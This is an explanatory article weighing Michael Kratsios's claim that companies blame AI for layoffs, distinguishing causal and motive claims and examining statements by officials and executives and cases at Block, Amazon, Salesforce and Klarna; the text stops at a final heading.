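# Michael Kratsios's claim that companies blame AI for layoffs, and the evidence for and against it

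## What Kratsios said and what it would take for it to be true

Several large American companies have cited artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason for layoffs, and economists, executives and officials disagree about how far to believe them. In August 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, said on a podcast that many companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because that explanation "plays better in the press". Blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons is commonly called AI washing.

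The dispute affects how to read news about AI and work. Employers usually give a public reason for layoffs, and most outsiders never get any other account of the decision. If companies choose that reason for how it sounds, even many announcements that mention AI may be very weak evidence of how it is affecting jobs.

### The exchange

Kratsios is director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, according to his written testimony to a House committee on July 22 (Kratsios, 2026). The speaker's biography in Upfront Summit's *The White House Agenda on Tech Policy* lists him as the office's thirteenth director, responsible for the nation's science and technology policy, including AI. In Trump's first term he was Chief Technology Officer of the United States and also ran research and engineering at the Pentagon. He then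 became managing director of Scale AI, a company that pays contract workers to label data for training AI models. Senator Maria Cantwell pressed him about the treatment of those workers in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025). The Labor Department, not his office, produces employment statistics.

Kratsios made the remark on Moonshots, the podcast of Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the XPRIZE competitions. Business Insider reported it around August 6, 2026. The same day, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarised that report, with the exchange in order, in *特朗普科技顾问直言：企业把AI当裁员挡箭牌 这听起来好听* (2026). The headline of IBTimes UK's *Trump Adviser Says Companies 'Blame' AI for Layoffs* (2026) included the English phrases "blame" and "it plays better in the press".

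Kratsios said he thought many companies now like to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because this gets them better news coverage. Diamandis added that if those companies also bring in more revenue with fewer people, their share price goes up. Kratsios agreed at once. He also said he was very optimistic about AI's long-term effect on jobs.

Kratsios named no company and cited no data in this exchange. The list of 17 companies that accompanied the story, including Uber, Snap and Block, came from Business Insider. He said "many" companies, not all, and presented the claim as his opinion. It also seems to have been an aside. Diamandis's *HYPER-EXPONENTIAL BREAKTHROUGHS* (2026), a newsletter about his conversation with Kratsios, covers laboratories that run experiments without people, five-year research grants and prizes for scientific breakthroughs, but does not mention layoffs.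 A passing comment deserves a fair reading, but not heavy reliance on its exact wording.

Kratsios had already expressed this optimism in a conversation that the Milken Institute (2026) published in May, where he called emerging technologies the future drivers of economic growth and "the places where Americans are going to be working". That forecast is separate from his claim about layoffs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees that some companies engage in AI washing but also thinks that real displacement of workers is coming, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune. Someone could equally believe that AI is behind most of today's cuts and that it will create more jobs than it destroys. Because Kratsios's job is to promote American leadership in AI, he has an obvious interest in AI not being blamed for unemployment, which is a reason to check his claim but not to dismiss it.

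### A claim about causes and a claim about motives

In one sentence, Kratsios made a causal claim, that the layoffs would have happened without AI, and a claim about motive, that companies blame AI because it makes a better story.

Altman described AI washing as companies "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", which is a causal claim. Jason Droege, who runs Kratsios's former employer, used nearly the same term in Semafor's *Scale's CEO says AI-related layoffs are often theater* (2026), where he said that firms were "washing the layoffs" and that the cuts were really ordinary "right-sizing". Both descriptions depend on what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. The counterfactual test for a particular company is to imagine that AI had never existed, with everything else about the company unchanged, and ask whether it would have made the same cut at about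 the same time.

Whether "the layoff would have happened anyway" is true depends on the layoff's size and timing. A company may have planned to dismiss some people regardless and then dismissed more because of AI, in which case there would have been a layoff anyway, but a smaller one. Timing matters because nearly every firm sheds staff eventually. If AI prompts a bank to close a back office in 2026 that it would otherwise have closed in 2031, the people who worked there lose five years of wages because of AI, even though the office would have closed anyway.

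The test is hard to apply to a single company. Platformer, a technology newsletter, asked an economist named Edwards whether AI really explained the layoffs at companies such as Amazon and Salesforce, or whether the companies were covering up their over-hiring during the pandemic. Edwards answered that we might never know, that "the company itself might not know", and that such decisions rarely have a single cause. A claim about many companies is easier to test. If AI is driving layoffs, jobs that AI can do should be disappearing faster than similar jobs that it cannot do, and a researcher can look for that without knowing any executive's reasons.

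The test also gives an odd result when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose a retailer had decided to move its support desk abroad but, just before signing the contract, found that a chatbot could handle the calls. The chatbot now does the work, but the jobs would have gone anyway. Kratsios's causal claim is true of this retailer, yet hardly anyone would call its press release dishonest for mentioning the chatbot. So even a cut in which software visibly replaces people does not strictly refute him unless we also know what the company would have done without AI.

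The motive claim needs its own evidence, because either claim can be true without the other. An insurer's software might really have taken over its claims letters, and its communications staff might advertise this because it makes the company look modern. The motive claim would then be true and the causal claim false. A chief executive might also sincerely credit AI with a cut that weak sales would have forced anyway. AI would not have caused that cut, but nobody would have chosen the explanation for its effect on reporters. If Edwards is right that companies may not know their own reasons, such honest mistakes could be common.

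Proof of a company's motive for blaming AI would therefore not prove what caused its layoffs, but it would make the company's announcements less useful as evidence. If a company would name AI just as readily when AI had nothing to do with a layoff as when AI was the whole reason, the public learns nothing about the cause from its announcement. Finding the cause would require other evidence, which might still show that it was AI.

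Diamandis's addition changes the claim about motive. Kratsios was talking about the press and Diamandis about shareholders, and a layoff credited to AI might please investors but frighten newspaper readers. Diamandis's mechanism is also incomplete. More revenue from fewer people should lift a share price whatever reason the company gives for the cuts. For the share price to explain why companies mention AI, investors would have to reward a cut credited to AI more than the same cut attributed to falling demand or past over-hiring. That claim is testable, and it is stronger than the claim that investors like cost savings.

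### Four routes from AI to a job cut

The newsletter essay *What's Really Behind The So-Called "AI Layoffs"?* describes executives as "picking from this menu" whenever they put "because" and "AI" in the same sentence. That is a better description than the usual arguments about AI layoffs offer, since they tend to consider only whether a machine took the job or AI was an excuse. There are at least four possible explanations.

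In a **replacement cut**, an employer cuts jobs because an AI system already does the work. The insurer with the automated claims letters is an example. Most people picture this kind of cut when they hear about someone losing a job to AI. It is also the easiest kind to check, since the software must exist and be doing something that an employee used to do.

In an **anticipatory cut**, the employer lays people off because it expects AI to do their work later. Edwards also raised this possibility, describing a company that is optimistic about AI's effects and decides it can go forward with fewer staff. When the employees leave, no AI system has taken over their work, so their colleagues absorb it or it goes undone. Even if the forecast proves wrong and the company has to hire again, AI was a cause of the cut and not a pretext, because the company would have kept these employees without the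 forecast. Evidence that no AI system is doing their work therefore rules out a replacement cut, but it is not enough to show AI washing.

In a **financing cut**, the employer dismisses people to free up money for AI, whether or not AI can do their work. Andrew Anagnost, the chief executive of the software company Autodesk, attributed a 2025 layoff to the need to shift resources. His notice was one of several that Fortune (2025) gathered to show how routinely technology companies mentioned AI when announcing bad news. Mind Matters' *Tech industry layoffs continue; AI's role remains unclear* summarises a bleaker version from the economist Gary Smith and the technology consultant Jeffrey Funk, who say that companies have spent vast sums on AI with little result and that this is one cause of layoffs.

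Smith and Funk offer that as an argument that AI is *not* the cause of job losses in technology, but under the counterfactual test it supports the opposite conclusion. If AI had never existed, companies would not have spent the money on it and might have kept the workers. People would have lost their jobs because AI worked badly, but AI would still be a cause. Kratsios could reply that, without AI, a company inclined to make expensive bets might have spent the same money on another fashionable technology and cut the same jobs to pay for it. Whether AI caused a cut made to finance it therefore depends on how unusual AI spending is compared with what the company would otherwise have bought.

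The last route is **customers lost to AI products**. For example, students who used to pay for a homework-help website start asking a chatbot instead. The website's income falls, and it lets go of tutors, engineers and accountants. The chatbot has arguably taken over the tutors' work, but nobody has automated the accountants' work, and the company may not use AI at all. Its managers could honestly give falling sales as the reason for the layoffs. The public record would then understate AI's role, which is the reverse of AI washing, and a complaint that companies blame AI too often doesn't help identify such cases.

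Anticipatory cuts, financing cuts and cuts that follow a loss of customers fit neither of the usual explanations, that AI replaced the workers or that they would have lost their jobs anyway. AI replaced few or none of these workers, because no AI system at the company is doing what they did. But without AI, the company would have had no such forecast, bill or competitor, and so no reason to dismiss them.

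Real announcements can be even harder to classify. When the online marketplace Etsy cut staff in 2026, a spokesperson told Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) that the company wanted to acknowledge "two truths". Replacing people was not the reason for the cuts, but Etsy did need certain skills "as AI becomes expected". AI may therefore have affected who left more than how many. If Etsy would have cut the same number without AI but kept different people, Kratsios is right about the total and wrong about some of the individuals. Axios reported that Etsy chose its wording deliberately, which fits his view that companies think hard about how a layoff will look, although Etsy's explanation was more awkward than simply blaming AI.

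### One firm and 1,000 jobs

Honest descriptions of a single layoff can differ widely, as an invented case shows. A firm announces that it will cut 1,000 jobs and credits AI for all of them. Announced cuts can take years, include vacant posts, or never reach their full size, but suppose that 1,000 people do leave. Suppose also that the reason for each cut is known. The firm would have cut 600 of the jobs anyway because it had over-hired. Another 300 are anticipatory cuts, and the remaining 100 are replacement cuts.

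| Question | Jobs |
|---|---|
| How many cuts did the firm credit to AI? | 1,000 |
| How many would it have made without AI? | 600 |
| How many did it make because of AI, by the counterfactual test? | 400 |
| In how many does an AI system already do the work? | 100 |

Kratsios has a good case against this firm. It overstated AI's part by a factor of two and a half, so 60 percent of the layoffs it attributed to AI are AI washing. (Altman, who thinks that both AI washing and real displacement occur, said he did not know the exact percentage.) But 400 people did lose their jobs because of AI, and applying "they would have done it anyway" to the whole announcement would overlook them.

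A newspaper that ran the headline "AI replaces 1,000 workers" would overstate the number replaced by a factor of ten. A reporter might instead count the 100 jobs that software now does and conclude that AI was a pretext for the other 900 cuts. That would overstate the AI washing by half, since 300 of those 900 people would still have their jobs if AI did not exist. The second mistake is easier to make because it starts from a correct count and looks like scepticism. Evidence that few companies have yet automated much work counts against replacement, but it supports Kratsios only if few jobs were cut in anticipation of AI, to finance it, or because customers were lost to it.

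The word "many" is also unclear, because it depends on which companies count. This firm counts on a loose reading, which includes any company that credits AI with some cuts it would have made anyway, but not on a strict reading, which includes only companies that would have made the whole layoff anyway. Ten firms exactly like it would all support Kratsios's claim on the loose reading and none would on the strict one, even though in both cases AI caused 4,000 of the job losses and the other 6,000 would have happened anyway. A count of companies therefore cannot show how much of the job loss AI caused, and Kratsios gave no count of jobs.

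The numbers also change over time. Suppose the software disappoints, and two years later the firm has refilled 200 of the 300 posts it cut in anticipation. AI still caused 400 dismissals, but it now explains a lasting fall in headcount of only 200, and a statistician who looked at employment after two years would find only that smaller effect.

To sort the 600 from the 300 in a real company, one would want documents from before the announcement. A hiring freeze that began when sales fell, or a budget that assumed a smaller staff before anyone proposed using AI, would suggest that the jobs would have been cut anyway. A plan that lowered headcount based on what the software was expected to do by the next year would suggest an anticipatory cut. Companies rarely publish either kind of document, and the same vacant job can appear in both.

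## Officials, executives and investors who agree or disagree

Companies rarely publish documents showing how they decide on layoffs, so much of the argument about AI's role relies on people who say they know how executives make these decisions. Several officials and technology leaders made the same accusation before Kratsios did, but few offered evidence and most had a stake in whether it was true.

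### Denying the losses and disputing the explanation

David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, came closest to Kratsios's wording. In December 2025 he said that employers attributed only 4.7 percent of layoffs to AI, and that even this figure was "probably inflated since it is self-reported", because chief executives would rather blame AI than their own poor performance (LatestLY, 2025). Sacks offered a number, which Kratsios did not, but calling it inflated assumes that employers err only by blaming AI too much. They can also blame it too little, for example when a homework-help website loses customers to a chatbot and attributes its layoffs to falling sales.

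Earlier, in August 2025, Sacks wrote on X that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" were overhyped, because AI models needed context, heavy prompting and people to check their output. His reasoning counts against the idea that companies cut jobs in 2025 because AI could already do the work, but it has little bearing on later cuts or on cuts made because companies expected the models to improve. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, noted that Sacks's investment firm had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House.

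Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, told CNBC on May 11, 2026, that the figures showed no sign of anyone losing work to AI at the moment, according to TechRadar's *There's no sign in the data*. Hassett was denying that AI had visibly eliminated jobs, whereas Kratsios was disputing the reason that many companies give for layoffs. Kratsios would be largely right about the invented firm that cut 1,000 jobs, 400 of them because of AI, but a flat denial of AI job losses would be wrong. Even if Hassett were right, companies that attributed a layoff to AI might have been sincere.

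Hassett, who has ready access to official statistics, said a task force was studying AI's future effect on the workforce. He also said companies that adopt AI tend to grow, even in staff, while those that don't "fall behind a little bit". But that may be because growing companies have more money to spend on AI. And if companies without AI do fall behind, some of their employees may lose their jobs because competitors use it. Droege, the head of Scale AI, told Semafor about the same pressure on less competitive companies, but he blamed their failure to adapt.

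Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, is closer to Kratsios's view than to that of the companies that blame AI for layoffs. In late May 2026, he cited weekly figures from the payroll company ADP in *Zero Evidence of AI-Related Job Losses* (Slok, 2026) and argued that the AI boom was creating work. He said firms were hiring specialists to install AI, and the construction of data centres was raising pay for AI experts. He called this the Jevons paradox, in which a technology that makes something cheaper raises demand so much that people use more of it. Here, they would use more labour.

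Slok added that employers might have created many more jobs in May than the 95,000 that forecasters expected. The official figure was 172,000, and Hassett said the labour market was "hitting on all cylinders", according to the Miami Herald's *Trump adviser Kevin Hassett says May jobs report shows labor market* (2026). Slok had been right about the total, but the total can rise even while some people lose their jobs to AI. The payments company Block dismissed roughly 4,000 people earlier in the year, a number that would barely show in a monthly gain of that size. By September, Slok still saw no evidence that AI was replacing workers, but he thought it was pushing down wages in the occupations most exposed to it (*AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them*, 2026).

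### The accusation from inside the technology industry

Executives and investors are better placed than officials to learn how companies choose their public explanations for layoffs. Altman, who sells AI to businesses, made his remark about AI washing in February 2026 but named no companies. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that he also expected the effect of AI doing people's jobs to become "palpable" within the next few years. His admission that AI washing and real job displacement both happen is more believable than a claim that only one does.

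Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the software company Palantir, wrote on X in June that everyone who had over-hired in 2021–2023, or was growing more slowly than budgeted, "now pretends they're laying people off 'due to AI productivity'". *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says executives who brag about their AI cuts* (Fore, 2026) quoted the post. Lonsdale also wrote that he knew "what hundreds of companies are doing", according to The Executive Brief's *Joe Lonsdale says layoffs blamed on "AI productivity" are cover*. If he has seen their budgets, he has the kind of evidence that the counterfactual test requires, but he gave no examples, and even evidence from hundreds of companies would not justify a claim about every company that over-hired or grew more slowly than budgeted.

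Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had made a similar remark a few days earlier. He suggested that executives who say AI let them fire two-thirds of their staff may really be losing to a competitor. But he was mainly warning them to stop saying it, because it would drive workers and voters towards Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own shares in AI companies. Karp therefore supports Kratsios's claim about the causes of layoffs but complicates his claim about motives, since Kratsios thinks blaming AI gets companies better coverage and Karp thinks they are "playing with that fire". Both could be right if executives misjudge the public or care more about their shareholders.

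Karp's own forecasts show that executives can be unreliable on this subject. In August 2025 he said that Palantir had 4,100 people and aimed to increase its revenue tenfold with 3,600. Its annual report for that year listed 4,429 full-time employees. If Palantir had announced the planned reduction as a layoff due to AI, the announcement would have been sincere but inaccurate.

Droege said that AI was still too unreliable for some financial decisions, where a mistake might cost a customer an extra $200,000 a year in taxes, and that Scale AI steers customers away from work the technology can't yet do safely. A seller has little to gain from admitting his product's limits, so this deserves more weight than his general complaint about other companies' layoffs. These limits make replacement cuts less likely in that kind of work. But Droege also said that customers often ask for automation to save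 money, and a customer that cuts staff before the automation works has made an anticipatory cut.

Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, said that layoffs can offset the high cost of AI and that AI is becoming the convenient explanation for any reduction in staff. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) paired her comment with Meta's dismissal of nearly 8,000 people in a year when it planned at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI. Her account supports Kratsios's claim that companies use AI as an excuse, but it also suggests that AI does cause some layoffs, because companies cut staff to pay for it.

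Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who doesn't speak for any company, believes AI won't lead to mass layoffs. Inskeep (2026) questioned him about this view in *Computer scientist on why he believes mass layoffs due to AI*. NPR's headline for the June 30 interview called mass layoffs due to AI a "convenient excuse". Kapoor's expertise is in what AI can do, and it doesn't give him special knowledge of why a particular board cut jobs.

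### Pandemic over-hiring as the rival explanation

The most common explanation for these layoffs, other than AI, is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put this most strongly on a podcast in March 2026. He said that every large company is overstaffed by at least 25 percent, most by 50 percent and many by 75 percent, and that "now they all have the silver bullet excuse" of AI. Angelo (2026), in *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*, reported no source for these estimates. A company with 75 percent more staff than it needs could dismiss 43 percent of its staff, about the share that Block let go. With estimates that high, over-hiring could account for almost any layoff, so the estimates don't help identify which layoffs it caused.

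There is stronger evidence that companies over-hired. Amazon doubled its headcount between 2019 and 2021, but that count includes warehouse workers, so it doesn't show how many office jobs were surplus. In 2023, when ChatGPT was still very new, Google's parent company, Alphabet, cut 12,000 jobs after its own hiring spree. Jack Dorsey, who runs Block and attributed its layoff to AI, conceded that over-hiring was part of the reason. His concession is the strongest testimony for Kratsios's claim because it weakens Dorsey's own explanation.

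Over-hiring explains why a company had surplus staff, but not why it waited until 2026 to dismiss them. Andreessen's explanation, that AI gave managers an excuse, is a problem for Kratsios's claim. If managers kept surplus staff for years and dismissed them only once they could blame AI, the same cut would not have come at about the same time without AI. By the counterfactual test, AI would then have caused the cut, even if its only role was as an excuse.

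Falling behind a competitor or missing a growth target would explain the timing better, because either can happen in any year. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks AI's effect on jobs, similarly thinks companies cite AI to cover for lower revenue and margins after they failed to cope with cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions.

Andreessen also argued that AI "literally until December" was not good enough to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting, so it "just can't have been AI". Even if he is right about the technology, his argument rules out only layoffs before December 2025 in which AI replaced workers. It doesn't cover the layoff Block announced in February 2026, or any earlier cuts that companies made because they expected AI to improve or wanted the money to buy it.

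### Forecasts of large losses

Many of the people who seem to contradict Kratsios are making forecasts, which could come true even if AI caused none of the layoffs that companies have blamed on it so far. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years.

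Amodei's main reason is that AI "broadly replicates human cognition", as Business Today (2026) quoted him in June. When a machine takes over one skill, people can learn another, but if the machine could learn the new skill just as well, they would have far fewer jobs to move to. He therefore thinks significant and lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". A month earlier he had sounded more hopeful, saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Everyone keeps their job if demand for the product also grows tenfold, but if it grows only fivefold, the company needs half the staff.

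Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market and did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He accepted, however, that hiring of young workers had softened in the jobs most exposed to AI. His assessment of the present is close to Hassett's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, pointed out the tension with warnings of severe job losses from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

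Some employers directly contradict Kratsios by saying that AI has reduced the staff they need. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, accused his peers of understating AI's effect on jobs. In 2025 he complained that many of them were "slightly not to the point" about a "massive shift" coming to office work, according to Burleigh (2026), in *Apollo chief economist says there's 'zero evidence' AI is killing jobs*. He knows Klarna's staffing firsthand, but he has also promoted the company as a leader in using AI.

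### Who gains from each story

One objection to people who play down AI job losses is that they profit from AI. TechSpot (2026) sarcastically raised this objection about Altman and the heads of Box, Dell and Goldman Sachs. Fear of unemployment could lead to taxes, regulation and opposition to data centres, all of which would cost AI investors money.

The White House also had a political interest. It promotes AI, which many Americans fear will take their jobs, and Kratsios spoke about three months before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters in June it would be very popular if AI companies gave something back to the public. But Sacks had been making much the same argument as Kratsios since August 2025, so the election can't be the whole explanation.

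A government facing voters in 2026 also has a reason to blame layoffs on over-hiring in 2021 rather than on weak consumer spending. Kratsios named no alternative cause on the podcast. Sacks did mention economic slowdowns, and his explanation is somewhat more credible because it was awkward for a presidential adviser to give.

But AI companies can also gain by exaggerating job losses, because a business will pay more for software that does an employee's whole job than for software that saves the employee an hour a week. David Stout, the founder of webAI, wrote that many technology founders predict mass displacement because they need to justify enormous investment. Altman therefore has reasons both to impress customers with what AI can replace and to reassure voters.

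Events in 2026 offer a rough test of these motives. Altman and Amodei both softened their forecasts in May while their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Rogelberg (2026) connected the two in the headline of *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*. Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" because fewer entry-level office jobs had disappeared than he had expected. In June, while Anthropic was still preparing its share sale, Amodei returned to his warnings and suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for a universal basic income. The share sale cannot easily explain both his softer tone in May and his harsher tone in June.

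Kratsios's allies are not independent sources either. Fortune (2025) reported that he, Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, all appeared at an AI event in Washington in July 2025. Karp and Lonsdale founded Palantir together, and Droege runs Kratsios's former employer. They may have reached their opinions separately or heard the same stories from the same people.

An AI investor's allegation of AI washing (blaming AI for layoffs made for other reasons) is weak evidence if the investor would probably make it whether the practice was common or rare. Suppose, for illustration, that AI washing is equally likely to be common or rare, and that an AI investor has a 90 percent chance of alleging it if it is common and an 80 percent chance if it is rare. One allegation would then raise the probability that it is common from 50 to about 53 percent. Allegations from eight investors who had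 each examined different companies would raise it to about 72 percent, but if the eight were repeating one another, it would stay near 53 percent.

Statements that went against the speaker's interest, such as Dorsey's concession about over-hiring and Droege's account of what AI can't yet do, are more useful than the others. Together with Altman's admission, they make it likely that some companies overstate AI's part in their layoffs. They don't establish that "many" do, because Dorsey described one company, Droege described the technology, and Altman said he did not know the percentage.

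## Companies that named AI as the reason for cuts

Kratsios's remark applies most clearly to the 17 companies on Business Insider's list. Some of them, and others that gave similar reasons, have published letters, memos and filings, so readers can compare each company's explanation with what it did before and after.

### How a company gets onto a list

A company qualifies for Business Insider's list, as 凤凰网科技 described it, by giving AI as a reason for its layoffs. It doesn't have to show that any software works, so the list records only stated reasons.

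Other lists use looser criteria. *AI Layoffs Tracker*, by Roger Lee, who runs the website Layoffs.fyi, includes every technology layoff that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether the aim was to replace people with AI, pay for AI, or respond to AI's disruption of a market. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* includes the software company HubSpot, although its chief executive denied that efficiencies from AI were the reason for its layoffs.

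The delivery company UPS shows how such lists go wrong. Gulf News' *AI job cuts* includes it among eight companies "replacing humans with bots" because its chief executive said machine learning and other new technology had made it possible to cut 20,000 jobs in 2025. But UPS had also decided that year to cut its deliveries for Amazon, its largest customer, by more than half, and it told investors the job cuts were connected to this drop in volume. With far fewer parcels to deliver, UPS would have needed fewer drivers and sorters even without AI.

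### Four checks on a company's explanation

A company that doubled its staff during the pandemic may well have had people to spare when it made the cuts. But its business may have doubled too, so headcount growth means little unless it is compared with sales growth.

Pressure on revenue or profit margins matters because a company with falling sales would probably have cut jobs even without AI. A company with rising sales has less need to use AI as an excuse, although its shareholders may still want higher profits.

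It also matters whether the company named the AI tool and the work it took over, because outsiders can check whether a chatbot answers a company's support calls but not a general claim about "AI efficiencies". If the company named neither, the cut is less likely to be a replacement cut, but no less likely to be an anticipatory or financing cut.

What a company does after the cuts is often the most revealing evidence. It may rehire, move the work abroad or change its explanation. Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank of Australia all reversed cuts they had made because of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026). In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 jobs because a voice bot was reducing calls to its staff. The workers' union said that calls were rising, and in August the bank apologised and offered the employees their jobs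 back.

The bank's cuts do not look like AI washing, because it seems to have believed its bot could do the work and would probably not have cut those jobs without it. Rehiring is also hard to interpret at technology companies. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards pointed out that the industry has long preferred to lay people off and hire younger workers who know the newest programming language, instead of retraining its staff. A software company that dismisses 1,000 people and then hires 500 with different skills may be doing what it would have done without AI.

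### Block

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced on February 26, 2026, that it would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, wrote to shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company", as Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press. In a longer extract that Banking Dive printed, he said that a much smaller team using Block's tools could already do more, which suggests that Block was replacing workers with AI. He also said that the tools' abilities were "compounding faster every week", which suggests that he was cutting partly because he expected the tools to improve.

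Block grew from 3,835 employees at the end of 2019 to almost 13,000 at the end of 2023, and Dorsey has conceded that it over-hired. But its business grew even faster. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that gross profit rose 24 percent to $2.87 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That was more than Block made in all of 2020, when it had about 5,500 employees. Cutting back to roughly its 2020 staffing when the business is several times as large goes well beyond correcting a hiring mistake.

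Block was not short of money, and told its shareholders that "2025 was a strong year for us" (Block, 2026). Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that the company was under pressure from a lagging share price and had been restructuring since 2024, with repeated rounds of cuts that it often tied to annual performance. In one of those rounds, in March 2025, Block dismissed 931 people, and Dorsey told staff that the aim was not "replacing folks with AI".

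Without AI, Block might have continued at the pace of those earlier rounds, about 1,000 dismissals a year, and taken four years to cut 4,000 people. If AI is the reason it cut them all at once, AI took one to three years of employment from most of them, even if every job would have gone eventually. Dorsey's denial in 2025 also makes him slightly more credible, because he could have blamed AI then but didn't. A sceptic could answer that AI had become a more attractive excuse by 2026.

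Dorsey was much vaguer about which work AI had taken over. Block had built its own AI tool, Goose, but he did not say which of the 4,000 jobs it was doing or how much of each.

Dorsey's later statements don't settle whether AI caused the cuts. In August he said that AI was helping Block develop and release products faster with little more than half its former staff (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). We would expect this if AI had made the remaining employees more productive, but also if the people who left had been surplus. By December he was attributing the layoffs to a chain of command that slowed the flow of information (Qué!, 2026, *Jack Dorsey despidos*). Companies were removing layers of management long before AI, so this explanation doesn't show that AI was the reason. It is more a change of emphasis than a new story, since Block had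 already said in February that it wanted smaller teams and a simpler organisation.

Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operating chief, said in October that companies were entering "a new frontier as to what the organization looks like", in which AI agents might appear on organisation charts. Rogelberg (2026) quoted her in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*. The headline suggests another motive, that companies reorganise to make their AI spending look worthwhile.

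Block looks most like the hypothetical firm whose 1,000 cuts had several causes. Over-hiring explains some of Block's 4,000 cuts, and AI, or Dorsey's faith in it, probably explains their speed and size. Block hasn't published enough for an outsider to work out how many cuts each cause accounts for.

### Amazon

Amazon repeatedly changed its explanation for cutting 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026, together nearly a tenth of its roughly 350,000 corporate staff.

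In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in a memo that AI agents would let the company reduce its corporate workforce within the next few years. *CEOs Look to AI to Replace Workers* treated this as a sign of what large American employers were planning. When Amazon announced the first 14,000 cuts on October 28, its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, described AI as "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and said the company needed fewer layers to keep up. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really about money and were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He blamed culture, saying Amazon had grown so fast that it had too many people and layers of management. In January Galetti announced the other 16,000 cuts as a way to reduce layers and bureaucracy.

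Amazon is the strongest case of AI washing among the companies considered here. Galetti partly attributed a large cut to AI, and then Jassy, who was responsible for the cut, said AI hadn't driven it. Neither executive named an AI tool or a task it had taken over. Much of Amazon's pandemic hiring was for its warehouses, but Jassy said the company had too many layers. Sales were rising by 13 percent a year, so weak demand was not the reason.

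Even so, the case is weaker than it looks. Galetti never said that AI was doing the work of the 14,000 people. Many readers concluded that by combining her letter with Jassy's June memo, so the press was partly responsible for blaming AI. Jassy's "not right now" also leaves open whether Amazon expected AI to do some of this work later. And he may have had reasons to play down both AI and money, since Amazon was spending enormous sums on data centres.

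Amazon's case also doesn't fit well with Kratsios's claim that companies blame AI because it makes a better story. After two days, Jassy replaced the AI explanation with a less flattering one, that his own company had become bloated.

### Customer support at Salesforce and Klarna

The best evidence of AI replacing workers comes from customer support. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in 2025 that his support staff had gone from about 9,000 people to about 5,000 and that he needed "less heads", according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026). He said Salesforce's own tool, Agentforce, had taken over answering customers' questions. The company said that its support staff were handling fewer cases and that it no longer needed to fill every vacancy.

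Salesforce gave a more complete account of its cuts than any other large company considered here. Its revenue was growing by about 10 percent a year, so it wasn't obviously in trouble. It had over-hired during the pandemic, going from about 49,000 employees at the start of 2020 to more than 79,000 three years later, but Benioff admitted this in January 2023, when he cut 10 percent of the staff. By 2025 Salesforce had already corrected for that hiring, and company-wide over-hiring wouldn't explain why support in particular shrank by 44 percent.

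Salesforce sells Agentforce to other companies, so Benioff was also advertising when he described its success. And 4,000 fewer jobs did not mean 4,000 dismissals. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of support workers into sales and other departments, and nobody is laid off when it leaves a vacancy unfilled. A list of "AI layoffs" that includes all 4,000 therefore overstates how many people lost their jobs, even if AI took over all the work.

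The payments company Klarna is a weaker example than it first seems. Gulf News reported that its workforce fell from around 7,000 in 2022 to roughly 3,000, and that an AI assistant introduced in 2024 does as much work as 700 full-time staff. But 700 is less than a fifth of the 4,000 jobs lost, and Klarna bought much of its customer service from outside contractors, so many of the people whose work the assistant took over were never Klarna employees. Klarna had also dismissed about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing on cost had lowered the quality of its customer service, and the company began hiring people for that work again.

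Klarna's AI assistant probably replaced a lot of routine work, but it accounts for much less of the fall in the company's headcount than Siemiatkowski's reputation as an AI pioneer suggests. Salesforce is the stronger example of AI replacing workers, because Klarna was recruiting in 2025.

### Atlassian, Meta and Oracle

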